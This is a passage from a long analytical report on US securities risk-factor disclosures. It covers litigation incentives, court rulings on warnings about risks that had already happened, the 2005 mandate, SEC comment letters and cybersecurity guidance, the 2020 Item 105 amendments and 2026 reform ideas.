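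The figures come from the 2018 working paper, whose text and tables give slightly different sample sizes (231 and 246 filings for the court sample, for example). The 2021 published version, *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, reaches the same general conclusion and adds evidence about how companies respond to rulings. After a judge approves a company's warnings, others in its industry borrow the wording more often. Peers also lengthen their own risk-factor sections in response to rulings on risk factors. This is closer to evidence of a mechanism, because companies changed their text after a court decision that most of them had no part in.

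Other research supports the idea that fear of lawsuits shapes how companies write their filings. *Bogging Down Investors* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of securities litigation makes financial reports harder to read. Companies whose reports became easier to read also made fewer negative statements about the future, especially about risk. The researchers took this as a sign that these companies had become less worried about whether their warnings were adequate.

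### A drafter's choice

In an invented example, the person writing the risk-factor section for a company worth $2 billion can describe a risk in general terms or name the supplier, the plant and the date. The company's lawyers estimate that a judge would find the general version inadequate 28% of the time and the specific version 42% of the time. This 14-point gap is about the same as the one Cazier and colleagues found, and the example assumes that the difference in wording causes it. An adverse ruling would cost the company an extra $20 million in legal fees and settlement.

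Expected cost = chance of a suit × chance of an adverse ruling × cost of that ruling

| Situation | Chance of a suit | General wording | Specific wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 2% | $112,000 | $168,000 | $56,000 |
| Year with a serious problem | 30% | $1.68 million | $2.52 million | $840,000 |

Suppose specific wording also makes investors slightly more confident and raises the company's value by 0.01%, or $200,000. The specific version is better for shareholders in an ordinary year, but the general version is better for the company in a year with a serious problem, which is when investors most need the details.

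The drafter may choose the general version even in the ordinary year. If a judge rejects the warnings, everyone will know who wrote them, but nobody can observe a 0.01% gain in the share price. A lawyer judged only on whether the warnings hold up in court will be more cautious than the shareholders would want.

The example leaves out the risk that a vague warning about the serious problem can itself become the basis of a lawsuit if the problem has already occurred.

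### When the risk has already happened

Suppose a valve maker's largest customer cancels its contract in January, and the company writes in its February 10-K, "We may lose a major customer." The statement is literally true, since the company could lose another one, but most readers would infer that it had not just lost its largest. Lawyers often compare this to a hiker who warns a companion that there might be a ditch ahead, while knowing that the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

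Google's parent company, Alphabet, was the defendant in an influential case of this kind. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers. The public had just learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly collected Facebook users' data. According to Justia's summary of *Rhode Island v. Alphabet, Inc.* (2021), Google and Alphabet chose to conceal the discovery. Alphabet's next two quarterly reports did not mention it and told investors that the company's risk factors had not materially changed since its last annual report, which had warned in general terms that cybersecurity problems could harm the business.

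Rhode Island, which had invested employees' pension money in Alphabet, sued. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit partly revived it in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). According to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit revives Alphabet securities fraud lawsuit on undisclosed social network security*, the judges held that Alphabet's warnings did not alert readers that some of the risks "may already have come to fruition". They relied partly on SEC guidance that companies should consider harm to their reputation and customer relationships when deciding whether a cybersecurity problem is material.

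Under the ruling, shareholders suing over an outdated warning must allege convincingly that the company knew it was outdated. Here they cited an internal memo about the flaw and facts suggesting that Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, was aware of it. The court also upheld the dismissal of claims about ten other statements. Alphabet then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether risk factors must disclose risks that have already occurred as well as future ones. The Court declined to hear the case, and Alphabet settled it in 2024 for $350 million.

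This kind of liability makes unchanged text risky, because a sentence that was accurate when the company wrote it can later become misleading. Cooley PubCo (2021), a law firm's blog for public companies, concluded that companies need to review their risk factors regularly.

### The Facebook case and SEC enforcement

The Ninth Circuit went further in 2023 in a suit against Facebook. The company's 2016 annual report had warned that outsiders could gain improper access to users' data, which could damage its reputation and business. Facebook already knew of Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data, but it argued that the harm to its business had not yet occurred. A majority of the judges let the claim proceed because the warning presented the misuse itself as if it had not happened.

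The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, heard arguments in November 2024, and dismissed the case later that month without deciding it. The Ninth Circuit's decision therefore remains binding in the western states, where many technology companies have their headquarters. *Clarifying the Legal Standard for Risk Factor Disclosures* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) describes courts as split on whether and when a company must disclose that a risk has already materialised.

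The SEC has used the same theory. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse of user data as merely hypothetical. In 2024 Unisys, an information-technology company, paid $4 million after the SEC found that it had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk although it knew of two intrusions. The 1995 safe harbor protected neither company because it applies only to private suits.

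The SEC sued SolarWinds after the attack on the company, partly over its cybersecurity warnings. A federal judge in New York threw out that part of the case in 2024. The judge observed that courts have fairly rarely upheld fraud claims based on the text of a warning, according to the law firm Katten's June 2026 review of recent rulings. The judge also reasoned that the law does not require maximum specificity, and that too much detail could mislead investors or help attackers.

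An earlier case gives the example of a company warning that the price of its main input may rise above $5. Readers will assume that the price is now below $5, whereas they would learn nothing about current prices from a warning that input prices may rise next quarter. A precise warning can therefore imply more about the present than a vague one, and each implied claim could be false.

### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

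Courts have since applied the theory beyond data breaches and outside the western states. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, had warned that it might have excess inventory and have to sell it at a discount. In 2025 the Second Circuit allowed shareholders to sue over that warning because they plausibly alleged that Peloton already had too much stock, was discounting it and was losing revenue. The trial judge had called the warning a classic forward-looking statement and applied the safe harbor, but the appeals court did not address whether that was correct.

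The Ninth Circuit addressed the question in February 2026, in a case against the toy maker Funko. Shareholders alleged that the company had warned of possible problems with its inventory, warehouse and computer systems when those problems were already happening. The court held that such a warning implies the problem has not yet occurred. Because that implication is about the present, the safe harbor for forward-looking statements did not apply.

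A company can also acknowledge a risk but say too little about its size. Hesai makes lidar, the laser sensors that help vehicles detect their surroundings. It warned in its prospectus that profit margins would fall as it sold more sensors for driver-assistance systems, which were cheaper than those for driverless cars. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York agreed that the warning was not boilerplate, because it identified the direction of the risk and its cause. But the judge allowed the suit against Hesai to continue because the company had not said how large the existing gap in margins was.

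In April 2026, a judge dismissed a shareholder lawsuit against MongoDB, a database company. The shareholders complained that a pricing change had slowed its growth. MongoDB's filings had warned that customers might use its main product, Atlas, more slowly than expected, and had disclosed that some customers had already declined to renew or expand their subscriptions. The judge found these warnings meaningful because they concerned the company's own business and the particular problem in dispute.

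The MongoDB ruling shows that specific warnings can win early dismissal, as Congress intended in 1995. It is only one case, so it doesn't contradict the finding that vague text did better on average up to 2015. No comparable count exists for the years since *Alphabet*. If judges now reject more warnings because the risk had already occurred, the legal advantage of vague text may have shrunk.

### Should a warning ever create liability?

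Some defence lawyers think the courts have made a basic mistake in treating an inadequate risk factor as a separate ground for a suit. Eichenberger and Zelichov, who represent companies in securities suits, argue in Katten's *Risk Factor Disclosures Should Not Create More Risk for Companies* (2023) that a risk factor can only excuse a company from liability for some other statement, and that a company whose warning is inadequate simply loses that excuse.

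In support, Eichenberger and Zelichov note that Item 105 calls for factors that make an investment "speculative or risky", which are words about the future. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit said that risk factors tell investors what may harm them and are not meant to report current harm. Eichenberger and Zelichov also say that judges took the Grand Canyon comparison out of context, since it came from cases in which a weak warning failed to protect a different misleading statement. Finally, they argue that companies that face liability for their warnings may make fewer forecasts, which would defeat the purpose of the safe harbor.

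The argument about context is persuasive as history, but it doesn't justify immunity for a sentence that misleads readers about the present just because it appears under the heading "Risk Factors". The conference report also counts against the argument, because the committee wrote that cautionary statements that misstate historical facts fall outside the safe harbor. Congress therefore did not expect every warning to be harmless. Complete immunity would also remove one of the few legal pressures on companies to update old text.

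Michael Kahn of the law firm Gibson Dunn has proposed a middle position, in which courts would treat risk factors as opinions. Under the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision, shareholders can challenge an opinion if the speaker did not sincerely hold it, if it contained a false statement of fact, or if it was misleading because the speaker left out facts about its basis. A company that called a data breach possible while knowing that one had occurred might still be liable for that omission. The proposal would give courts a clearer test but would not necessarily end this kind of case.

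Kahn also suggests that companies state that their risk factors are opinions about the future. After the *Alphabet* ruling, a legal note on Mondaq similarly recommended a disclaimer that a listed risk may already have occurred. Any company could add this sentence, and investors still wouldn't know which of the listed risks had come true. If courts accept the disclaimer, companies can avoid liability for misleading boilerplate by adding more boilerplate. Otherwise, they will have to check each warning against what they already know.

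## What happened when voluntary disclosure became mandatory?

Court rulings cover only companies that have been sued, but fear of a lawsuit may also affect what other companies write. Researchers can examine this by comparing the risk factors companies disclosed voluntarily in the decade after the 1995 act with those they disclosed after the SEC made them compulsory.

### Companies with and without reason to fear a lawsuit

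Nelson and Pritchard compared companies at high and low risk of a shareholder lawsuit from 1996 to 2010. They first estimated each company's chance of facing a shareholder class action in a given year, using its size, share returns, worst single-day return, trading volume, industry and a few other traits. The risk was concentrated in a few companies. The average chance was 13% in the riskiest tenth of companies and under 4% in the next tenth, while the median company's chance was 0.7%.

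The researchers drew the 181 companies in the high-risk group at random from those that had ranked in the top decile at least once between 1996 and 2004. The low-risk group contains 112 companies that had never ranked above the sixth decile. The researchers had to find the early warnings by hand, because before 2005 companies had no fixed place for them and usually put them in the description of the business or in management's discussion.

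Low-risk companies were expected to write little about their risks. Listing weaknesses can help competitors and harm managers' careers, and a company unlikely to be sued gets little legal benefit in return.

### How the text changed

The median length of risk-factor disclosures at high-risk companies rose from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010, growing steadily both before and after the mandate. At low-risk companies, the median stayed under 600 words until the mandate and then jumped, but it was still usually less than half the high-risk median. Some of the remaining gap reflects exemptions, since after 2005 nearly a third of the low-risk group's filings came from companies small enough to qualify for reduced disclosure.

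The table gives medians for each group in each period. The share of filings without risk factors comes from the paper's counts of usable observations.

| Measure | High risk, 1996–2004 | High risk, 2005–2010 | Low risk, 1996–2004 | Low risk, 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 2,250 | 5,400 | 240 | 2,600 |
| Resemblance to last year's text | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Fog index | 21.4 | 21.7 | 23.0 | 20.9 |
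| Filings with no risk factors | 3% | 0% | 17% | Under 1% |

Before the mandate, the companies with more to fear from lawsuits wrote more, revised their text more and used easier sentences.

These differences remained after controlling for company size, growth, auditor and the style of management's discussion. With these controls, high-risk companies wrote about 3.7 times as many words as low-risk ones under the voluntary regime and about twice as many under the mandate. The difference in readability was no longer significant after 2005. The difference in resemblance to the previous year's text was also no longer significant once 2005 itself was excluded. Many low-risk companies wrote a new section that year, so their text had little in common with the year before.

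The before-and-after comparison partly involves different companies. The high-risk group included about 120 filings a year before the mandate and 66 a year afterwards, because many companies had dropped out of the sample. Those that remained were larger on average.

### Did the laggards improve, or did the leaders lose their distinction?

Nelson and Pritchard also tested whether longer risk-factor disclosures were associated with higher beta and volatility over the following year. Under the voluntary regime, they were for high-risk companies but not for low-risk ones, and the difference between the groups was highly significant. Under the mandate, the difference was not significant for either beta or volatility. In a later abstract, they say the quality of the text converged because low-risk companies improved.

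The market results are less clear. The next table converts the paper's estimates into the change that accompanies a doubling of the word count, with volatility in percentage points.

| Outcome in the following year | High risk, voluntary | High risk, mandatory | Low risk, voluntary | Low risk, mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | +0.030 | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.001 (not significant) | +0.011 (not significant) |
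| Volatility | +0.04 | +0.12 | −0.07 | +0.10 |

For beta, the gap closed mainly because the leaders' text stopped predicting it. The laggards' text had not predicted beta before 2005 and did not do so reliably afterwards. The laggards' text did become a better guide to volatility. Before the mandate, laggards that wrote more had less volatile shares the next year, but afterwards longer text was associated with higher volatility, as expected if riskier companies have more to disclose. The leaders' text also became more strongly related to volatility.

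The financial crisis may explain part of the volatility result. Share prices moved much more in 2008 and 2009 than in most earlier years, and when all volatility is higher, the same relation between length and risk produces a larger estimate. The paper reports tests of the difference between the groups in each period but not of the change within each group, so the apparent loss for the leaders and gain for the laggards could be partly noise. The paper also covers far fewer filings after the mandate than before it (619 compared with 1,614), which makes any remaining gap harder to detect.

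Length may also have become less useful for telling companies apart. When disclosure was voluntary, some high-risk companies wrote a few lines and others wrote thousands of words, and an investor could learn something from the choice. After 2005 they all wrote at length, and the standard deviation of the logarithm of their word counts fell from 1.91 to 0.57. When the law requires every company to write a long warning, readers have to compare the contents to tell the companies apart.

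The results from the text measures are similarly mixed. Low-risk companies clearly wrote more, and their median Fog score fell by about two years of schooling. But the year-to-year similarity of their text dropped in 2005 and soon returned to its old level, so many of them apparently wrote a new section once and then went back to copying. High-risk companies repeated slightly more of their text than before. Some of that increase is due to length, since the same number of edits changes a smaller share of a longer section, and management's discussion also became more repetitive over the same years.

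The mandate was therefore most useful to investors in companies that had previously disclosed almost nothing. There is little sign that it improved disclosure at companies that already had a reason to write carefully.

### What an obligation adds to a choice

A company that discloses by choice can stop when it has bad news, and investors know this. In 2008 the SEC exempted companies worth less than $75 million from some disclosure requirements. Cheng, Liao and Zhang (2013, reviewed in Nelson and Pritchard) found that shares became harder to trade at exempt companies that stopped disclosing and, to a lesser extent, at those that continued. Investors apparently valued the requirement to disclose as well as the information. An AI developer that publishes system cards by choice can also stop.

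Mandates can also lead companies to leave a market. In 1999, companies whose shares traded on the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation service for small stocks, became subject to the SEC's reporting rules. Bushee and Leuz (2005) found that many moved to the less regulated Pink Sheets. Companies on the board that already filed reports gained value, which suggests that investors trusted the market more when every company on it had to report.

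### Fear of lawsuits and vague wording

The finding that companies facing more lawsuits wrote fuller and more up-to-date warnings seems to conflict with Cazier and colleagues' finding that judges were less likely to reject vague text. The two studies agree on length, because the companies with the most to fear from lawsuits wrote the most, and longer text did better in court.

The studies measured different things on the other features. Nelson and Pritchard did not measure specificity, and a company can rewrite its warnings every year without adding a name or figure. For example, changing "we may lose customers" to "we may lose customers or suppliers" makes the warning less similar to the previous year's and covers more outcomes. Frequent revision can also help a company legally, as the ruling in *Asher v. Baxter* showed.

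The evidence that fear of lawsuits caused the differences is stronger for length than for revision or readability. Factors that predict a lawsuit, such as a large one-day fall in the share price, are also signs of a troubled business, which would have more to report whether or not it feared a suit. Comparing a company with itself over time reduces this problem. When a company's estimated chance of a lawsuit rose by ten percentage points, it added about 120 words under the voluntary regime and about 680 under the mandate, though the 680-word increase was significant only at the 10% level. A rising chance of a suit had no detectable effect on revision or readability.

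This may help explain why Fu and colleagues, who studied whole financial reports, concluded that litigation risk makes them harder to read. High-risk companies could write more clearly than low-risk ones for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, even if the threat of being sued makes each company's writing less clear.

Companies did not shorten their warnings when the chance of a lawsuit fell. Keeping an old warning does a company almost no harm, so it tends to stay in unless it becomes obviously irrelevant, as warnings about the "Year 2000" computer problem did in 2001. A company whose legal risk rises and falls several times will therefore end up with a longer risk-factor section than one whose risk stays the same. Gaulin found that companies do remove individual risk factors, but a section can still grow if they add more than they remove.

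### Comment letters to other companies

Once the risk-factor section became mandatory, SEC staff could question what companies wrote in it. Their comment letters are public, so other companies can read them. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) found in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* that companies that had not received a letter changed their risk factors more in the following year if the SEC had commented on the risk factors of the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers.

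More change does not necessarily mean better text, so the researchers also measured how much of each section was specific to the company by removing most of the content common to its industry or to companies in general and counting what was left. After the SEC commented on an industry leader's risk factors, companies that had not received a comment letter themselves included more company-specific content, and those that included more were less likely to receive a letter about their next filing.

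That last result is hard to reconcile with Cazier and colleagues' finding that industry-standard wording reduced the chance of a letter but specific text did not. The two studies define specificity differently, one by what remains after removing shared content and the other by counting names and figures. Timing may matter too, because a company that has just read the staff's questions to the industry leader can answer them in its own filing. Detail on other subjects would not help it in the same way.

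Some of the rewriting may have been a response to industry-wide shocks. If the price of oil collapses, SEC staff may question the largest driller about it, but the other drillers would rewrite their warnings anyway. The increase in company-specific content is harder to explain by such shocks, since they should mostly add content that companies in the industry share.

The effects of the letters can also spread through accounting firms. Bills et al. found spillover among companies in the same industry that use the same audit office, in their footnotes about goodwill, the premium a company pays when it buys another business.

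Court rulings lead competitors to borrow approved wording, whereas staff questions to an industry leader lead them to add detail of their own.

### The 2011 guidance on cybersecurity

In 2011, five US senators complained to the SEC that companies reported cybersecurity problems inconsistently. Five months later, on 13 October, SEC staff issued guidance telling companies that existing rules could require them to disclose material cyber risks and incidents. The guidance created no new rule, but staff followed it with comment letters to about 50 companies, starting in 2012. *Investigating the impact of publicly announced information security breaches* (Cereola and Dynowska, 2019) reports that this pressure led at least two companies, Amazon and Google, to disclose known breaches.

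Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, tested whether the warnings were related to later incidents. Before the guidance, companies that included a cybersecurity risk factor were more likely to report an incident afterwards. After the guidance, the presence of a warning was no longer significantly related to later incidents. The length of the warning was related to later incidents. Li and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have unintentionally encouraged companies to include a warning regardless of their risk.

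A hypothetical example shows how a warning can lose its value without becoming less true. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 companies warn about cyberattacks, and that 5% of those companies suffer a breach in the following year, compared with 2% of the others. Regulators then draw attention to cyberattacks, and 500 of the 600 that had not warned add a warning, though no company's risk has changed.

| | Companies | Breaches | Breach rate |
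|---|---|---|---|
| Before: warned | 400 | 20 | 5.0% |
| Before: silent | 600 | 12 | 2.0% |
| After: warned | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |
| After: silent | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |

The gap between the two groups falls from 3 percentage points to 1.3 and becomes much harder to detect, because a single extra breach among the 100 companies that give no warning would raise their rate to 3%. The 400 companies that warned first face the same risk as before, but a reader can no longer identify them by looking for a warning.

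Warnings can still differ in content after their presence has stopped being informative. Florackis and colleagues' wording score, for example, predicted attacks in a sample running to 2018, well after the guidance. Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013), cited by Cereola and Dynowska, found that companies that described in their risk factors how they reduced the risk were less likely to announce a breach later.

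Cereola and Dynowska found that the number of S&P 500 companies mentioning cybersecurity in their risk factors rose by 23% after the guidance. The warnings did not include details of actual breaches, and companies tended to leave even publicly reported breaches out of their 10-Ks. The researchers think differing views of what counts as a material breach may explain part of this.

The main example is Yahoo, which suffered a breach in 2013 that affected 3 billion users by its final estimate, and another in 2014 that affected over 500 million. Its 10-Ks for 2013, 2014 and 2015 used the same general warning that users might leave "if our security measures are breached", and mentioned neither breach. Its 10-K for 2016 was the first to disclose a breach. A search for cybersecurity terms would have counted Yahoo as disclosing the risk in all three earlier years.

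The guidance got more companies to mention the subject, which is the easiest result to check, but it did much less to make them say what had happened. The comment letters seem to have worked better with Amazon and Google, perhaps because SEC staff asked each company about its own breaches, and a general warning would not have answered the question.

### More forecasts after the mandate

The 2005 rule also affected what companies wrote outside the risk-factor section. It made most companies publish the kind of warnings that the safe harbor requires, so companies that had kept quiet about their plans for fear of a lawsuit might feel safer discussing them.

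Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, estimated the mandate's effect by comparing two groups of firms. Late disclosers began to publish risk factors only when the SEC required it. The rule changed little for early disclosers, who already published risk factors, so they show what would probably have happened without it. For example, if late disclosers had gone from 40 forward-looking sentences to 55 while early disclosers went from 60 to 66, the estimated effect would be 15 − 6 = 9 sentences.

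The late disclosers did increase their forward-looking statements by more. Huang (2021, *How Companies Can Protect Against Securities Class Action Lawsuits*) adds that their statements in management's discussion also became more optimistic, mostly because they made more positive statements rather than fewer negative ones. Their risk factors became longer and more specific after the mandate, which accounted for the increase in forward-looking statements.

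Huang gives two reasons why managers might feel safer. If the company gave warnings, a judge is more likely to dismiss a suit and shareholders are less likely to bring one. Shareholders' lawyers usually get paid only if they win or settle, so they have reason to avoid cases they expect a judge to dismiss. An article from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where two of the researchers work, reports that late disclosers previously sued by shareholders were particularly quick to issue forecasts after the mandate. This supports the legal explanation, because these managers knew best what a lawsuit costs.

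Huang and colleagues found that outsiders' information about late disclosers improved relative to their information about early disclosers. Part of this improvement came directly from the mandate and part through the additional positive forecasts. If the safe harbor gave companies a "license to lie", as its critics worry, more optimistic forecasts could instead have left investors worse informed.

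Before 2005, companies chose which group they were in, so other differences between the groups could have affected how their forecasting changed. Some forecasts could also have been misleading even though forecasting improved on average. Still, the finding weakens the complaint that risk factors written for lawyers are useless to investors. A generic warning may contain no useful information but still make the company willing to publish a sales forecast that does. Huang acknowledges that the same legal incentive leads companies to include long passages that look like boilerplate in their filings.

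## Did the SEC's 2020 amendments reduce boilerplate?

In 2020 the SEC went beyond guidance and comment letters and changed the risk-factor rule, hoping for shorter sections with fewer generic warnings. Large companies' sections have since become longer and somewhat better organised, but there is little evidence that investors learn more from them.

### What the SEC changed

The SEC adopted the amendments to Item 105 in August 2020, and they took effect on 9 November. To justify them, it cited Beatty and colleagues' finding that risk-factor sections grew by more than 50% from 2006 to 2014, while the rest of the 10-K grew by about 10%. The amendments rely on weaker incentives instead of a page limit, the most direct remedy, because commenters opposed a limit when the SEC considered one in 1997 and again later. Many said that companies wrote at length because they feared lawsuits over omitted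 risks.

| Change to Item 105 | Intended effect | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones | They drop risks that would not matter to a reasonable investor | Drafters, who must judge each risk |
| A section of more than 15 pages needs a summary of at most two pages | Companies write less, or readers get an overview | Companies with long sections |
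| Companies group risks under headings | Readers find a subject faster | Companies that had no headings |
| Generic risks go at the end, under "General Risk Factors" | Companies tailor their warnings to avoid the label | Companies that keep generic warnings |

Taken literally, the change to "material" broadened the rule. Under the old wording, a company with 40 material risks could have described only the worst 15, but the new wording covers all 40. But the SEC had asked for the "principal" or "most significant" risks since 1964, and the lists had still grown. It hoped the new word would make companies consider whether an investor would care about each risk. Chevron and others doubted the change would shorten the lists. Another commenter pointed out that shareholders also sue over immaterial omissions, so a company may list immaterial risks to be safe.

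The SEC meant the summary requirement to discourage long risk-factor sections. SEC staff estimated that about 40% of filers had sections longer than 15 pages. The SEC expected some to shorten theirs to avoid writing a summary, if that incentive outweighed their fear of lawsuits. Commenters objected that investors might read only the summary and that shareholders might sue over what it left out. The SEC responded by capping the summary at two pages and noting that companies could leave some risks out of it.

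This incentive is strong only near the threshold. A company with 16 pages can avoid the summary by cutting one page, but a company with 37 pages would have to cut 22. Once a company includes the summary, it can add more pages without triggering any further requirement. A company with 12 pages can add three without needing a summary.

The SEC meant the "General Risk Factors" caption to discourage generic warnings by making them easy to spot. Allen Huang, who had studied how the 2005 mandate affected companies' forecasts, cautioned the SEC that a warning under this caption might no longer count as "meaningful" under the 1995 safe harbor. Companies might then present most or all of their risks as specific, or make fewer forecasts. The SEC replied that the caption alone should not affect the safe harbor. But judges decide that question in private lawsuits, so a cautious lawyer might still avoid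 the caption. The SEC also declined to define a general risk, so each company had to classify its own warnings.

Headings had a more modest purpose: to save readers time. General Motors objected that grouping risks by subject would stop companies from listing them in order of importance, as many did. Some investors wanted the SEC to require that order, but the SEC left the choice to companies because risks can be hard to rank. The order seems useful. Chin, Liu and Moffitt (2026) found in *Voluntary Disclosure Through the Prominence of Risk Factors in the 10-K* that companies tend to put more serious risks near the top, and that investors can use a risk's position to anticipate whether it will become a real problem. Grouping could weaken this signal, since a serious legal risk may now come after a dozen minor operational ones.

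### Did the sections get shorter?

The accounting firm Deloitte and the University of Southern California have surveyed the filings of more than 400 large US companies in the S&P 500 in every annual reporting season since the amendments. *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, 2021) covers the first season, and *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Kingsley and Jaconi, 2026) covers the fifth. The table also draws on the reports for the years between: *Climate Risk Factors Soar at Largest Public Companies* (2023), *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024), and a 2023 report by the Peter Arkley Institute for Risk Management and Deloitte.

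| Season, by the spring in which it ended | Average pages | Companies that added pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before the amendments | 12.2 | |
| 2021 | 13.3 | 79% |
| 2022 | 13.6 | 60% |
| 2023 | 13.6 | 45% |
| 2024 | 13.7 | Over 45% |
| 2025 | 14.3 | Over 56% |

The average section grew by about two pages, or 17%. The number of risk factors rose only from 30 to 32, so most of the growth came from longer descriptions. Kingsley and colleagues saw no effect on the number of risk factors when the standard switched to "material". The required summaries account for about a fifth of the extra length. In the 2025 season, 28% of companies included one, and these summaries averaged 1.6 pages, which adds about 0.45 pages to the overall average.

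These figures don't show how long the sections would have been without the amendments. The largest increase came in the first season, when companies were adding warnings about COVID-19. The sections had also been growing for years, and had grown faster in the first years of the mandate than they did after the amendments. The amendments may have slowed the growth, or companies may have had less left to add. The surveys can't separate these explanations because the new rule applied to all the companies at once, leaving no comparison group.

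The 15-page threshold does seem to have changed what some companies did. In the first season, 32 companies cut their sections from more than 15 pages to 15 or fewer, and only one of them included a summary. About 83 companies, or 19% of the sample, were above the threshold. Atkins relied on this survey in February 2026 when he said that some companies may have cut their sections to avoid the summary, but many more had kept the length and added one. The figures support his claim. The incentive to cut was small, but the figures also imply that more than a quarter of the companies previously above the threshold went below it.

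However, a page count doesn't show whether those companies removed boilerplate, useful detail or white space. The S&P 500 may also be a poor guide to smaller companies, since the SEC's estimate for all filers was 40%, twice the share found here.

Swift and Colon (2024), in *A Content Analysis of the Modernization of Regulation S-K*, compared 300 filings by 75 of the 100 largest companies, from two years before the amendments and two years after. The later risk-factor sections were longer and used more negative words, but their Fog index did not change significantly. Swift and Colon also read the filings and found that many companies had trimmed their sections to slightly under 15 pages. This study has no comparison group either, and the pandemic could explain both the length and the tone. Swift and Colon measured repeated text only in the section on lawsuits, so this doesn't show whether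 the risk factors became more or less generic.

### What happened to the layout

The amendments had their clearest effect on layout. Nearly half of the 439 companies in the first survey used headings for the first time, and only six used none. The average section had five headings with six risk factors under each.

Many of the headings are too general to help a reader find a particular risk. The most common include "business", "operational" and "financial". More than 70 companies put at least 20 risk factors under a single heading in the first season, and 75 did so in the fifth, when the longest group had 54 risk factors. More than half of the companies used the same number of headings in all five years, so they seem to have kept their original structure.

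About a third of companies used the "General Risk Factors" caption, usually for around five risks. The risks under it made up roughly one in twenty of all the risk factors in the sample. Dyer and colleagues, even with a strict definition, found that 29% of risk-factor text was boilerplate. Their study used older filings and counted words instead of risk factors, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain all of it. Most generic warnings are probably still mixed in with the specific ones.

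The surveys describe using the caption as contrary to the SEC's advice, because the SEC wanted companies to tailor their warnings so that they wouldn't need it. But a company that labels five generic warnings may help readers more than one that spreads the same five under other headings. Kingsley and colleagues found that every risk companies commonly labelled general, such as litigation or the loss of key staff, appeared under an ordinary heading in other companies' filings. A filing without the caption may therefore still contain generic warnings.

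The summaries also fell short of what the SEC had in mind. Most companies copied all or most of their risk-factor titles into a list, often word for word and in the same order. Only 21 companies ranked the risks by priority or listed fewer than half of them, although the SEC had allowed companies to leave risks out. A full list is safer for a company that fears a lawsuit over an omission, but it gives the reader little more than a table of contents. More than 20 companies placed the summary outside the risk-factor section, in some cases within or after their note on forward-looking statements, where it can also support the safe harbor for those statements.

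### Did investors learn more?

In *Connecting the Dots*, Durney, Smith and Wynes (2021) tested the summary directly by giving retail investors a modified 10-K. Some versions had a summary of the kind the SEC now requires, and others had links between the risk factors and the financial statements. For example, a link might take the reader from the value of a company's inventory to a warning that a new product could make the old stock unsellable.

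The published version of *Connecting the Dots* reports results for 100 retail investors, who spent an average of about 19.5 minutes on the document. The summary did not significantly change how risky they thought the company was (p = 0.456). The links raised their perceived risk in cases where it should have been higher (p = 0.007), but had no significant effect on 92 professional investors, who may already know how to connect a warning to the accounts.

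The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a small benefit from the summary. It also didn't test whether a summary helps people decide which filings to read. Still, the results suggest that amateur investors struggle less with the length of the risk factors than with working out what each one means for the company's finances, which a list of titles doesn't help them do.

Quarterly reports from 2025 give another indication of how current companies keep their risk factors. Companies must report material changes to their risk factors in these reports, and in early 2025 the Trump administration was rapidly changing US trade policy. Kingsley and Jaconi checked the first quarterly report that each of 427 companies filed after 2 April. Only 94 had updated their risk factors, and 81 of those updates mentioned trade policy. Thirty of the 94 companies reprinted the whole section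 with changes, and the other 64 added between one and seven separate risk factors.

The other 333 companies did not necessarily break the rule. Some may have been little affected by tariffs, and others may have covered them in an annual report filed a few weeks earlier. But a broad warning also reduces the need for quarterly updates. A company that has written "changes in trade policy could harm our business" can leave that sentence alone when tariffs change, while a company that named a country and a rate must revise its text. The 2020 amendments did nothing to offset this advantage of generic text.

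The amendments also left the liability rules unchanged. According to Cazier and colleagues, judges had been less likely to reject long, vague warnings, so a company that shortened its risk-factor section to avoid the two-page summary would have given up some legal protection. The SEC had recognised this trade-off in 2020, and it became the main subject of the debate in 2026.

### Atkins's two ideas

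On 13 January 2026, Atkins invited comments on all of Regulation S-K. He wanted to base its requirements on financial materiality, adjust them to a company's size and maturity, and encourage more companies to go public. In a speech in Dallas the following month, he offered two ideas for risk factors, one for each view of their purpose.

Atkins suggested that if risk factors are mainly a message from managers to investors, the risks that apply to most companies, such as new legislation, geopolitical conflict and natural disasters, could go in a shared list. The SEC or the company itself would publish the list outside the annual report, and a company could refer to it and add to it where necessary. He compared the list to the general terms and conditions of any investment in securities. The valve maker in the earlier example could refer to the list for recessions and hurricanes, then use its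 own section to explain what would happen if Halden Marine left.

A shared list of general risks makes sense if companies want to inform investors but feel obliged to mention the obvious. It would work less well if they include general warnings to protect themselves in court. Because the list would fit every company, judges might not accept it as a "meaningful" warning for any particular one, and lawyers would then advise companies to keep their own version as well.

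Atkins suggested that, if risk factors are mainly a legal defence, the SEC could adopt a new safe harbor. Under this rule, a company would not make a material omission by failing to disclose the effects of publicised events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies. The rule could apply to some or all of the anti-fraud provisions, so, unlike the 1995 safe harbor, it might limit the SEC's own cases as well as private ones. Companies could leave out a general warning about war or recession without worrying that shareholders would sue over its absence.

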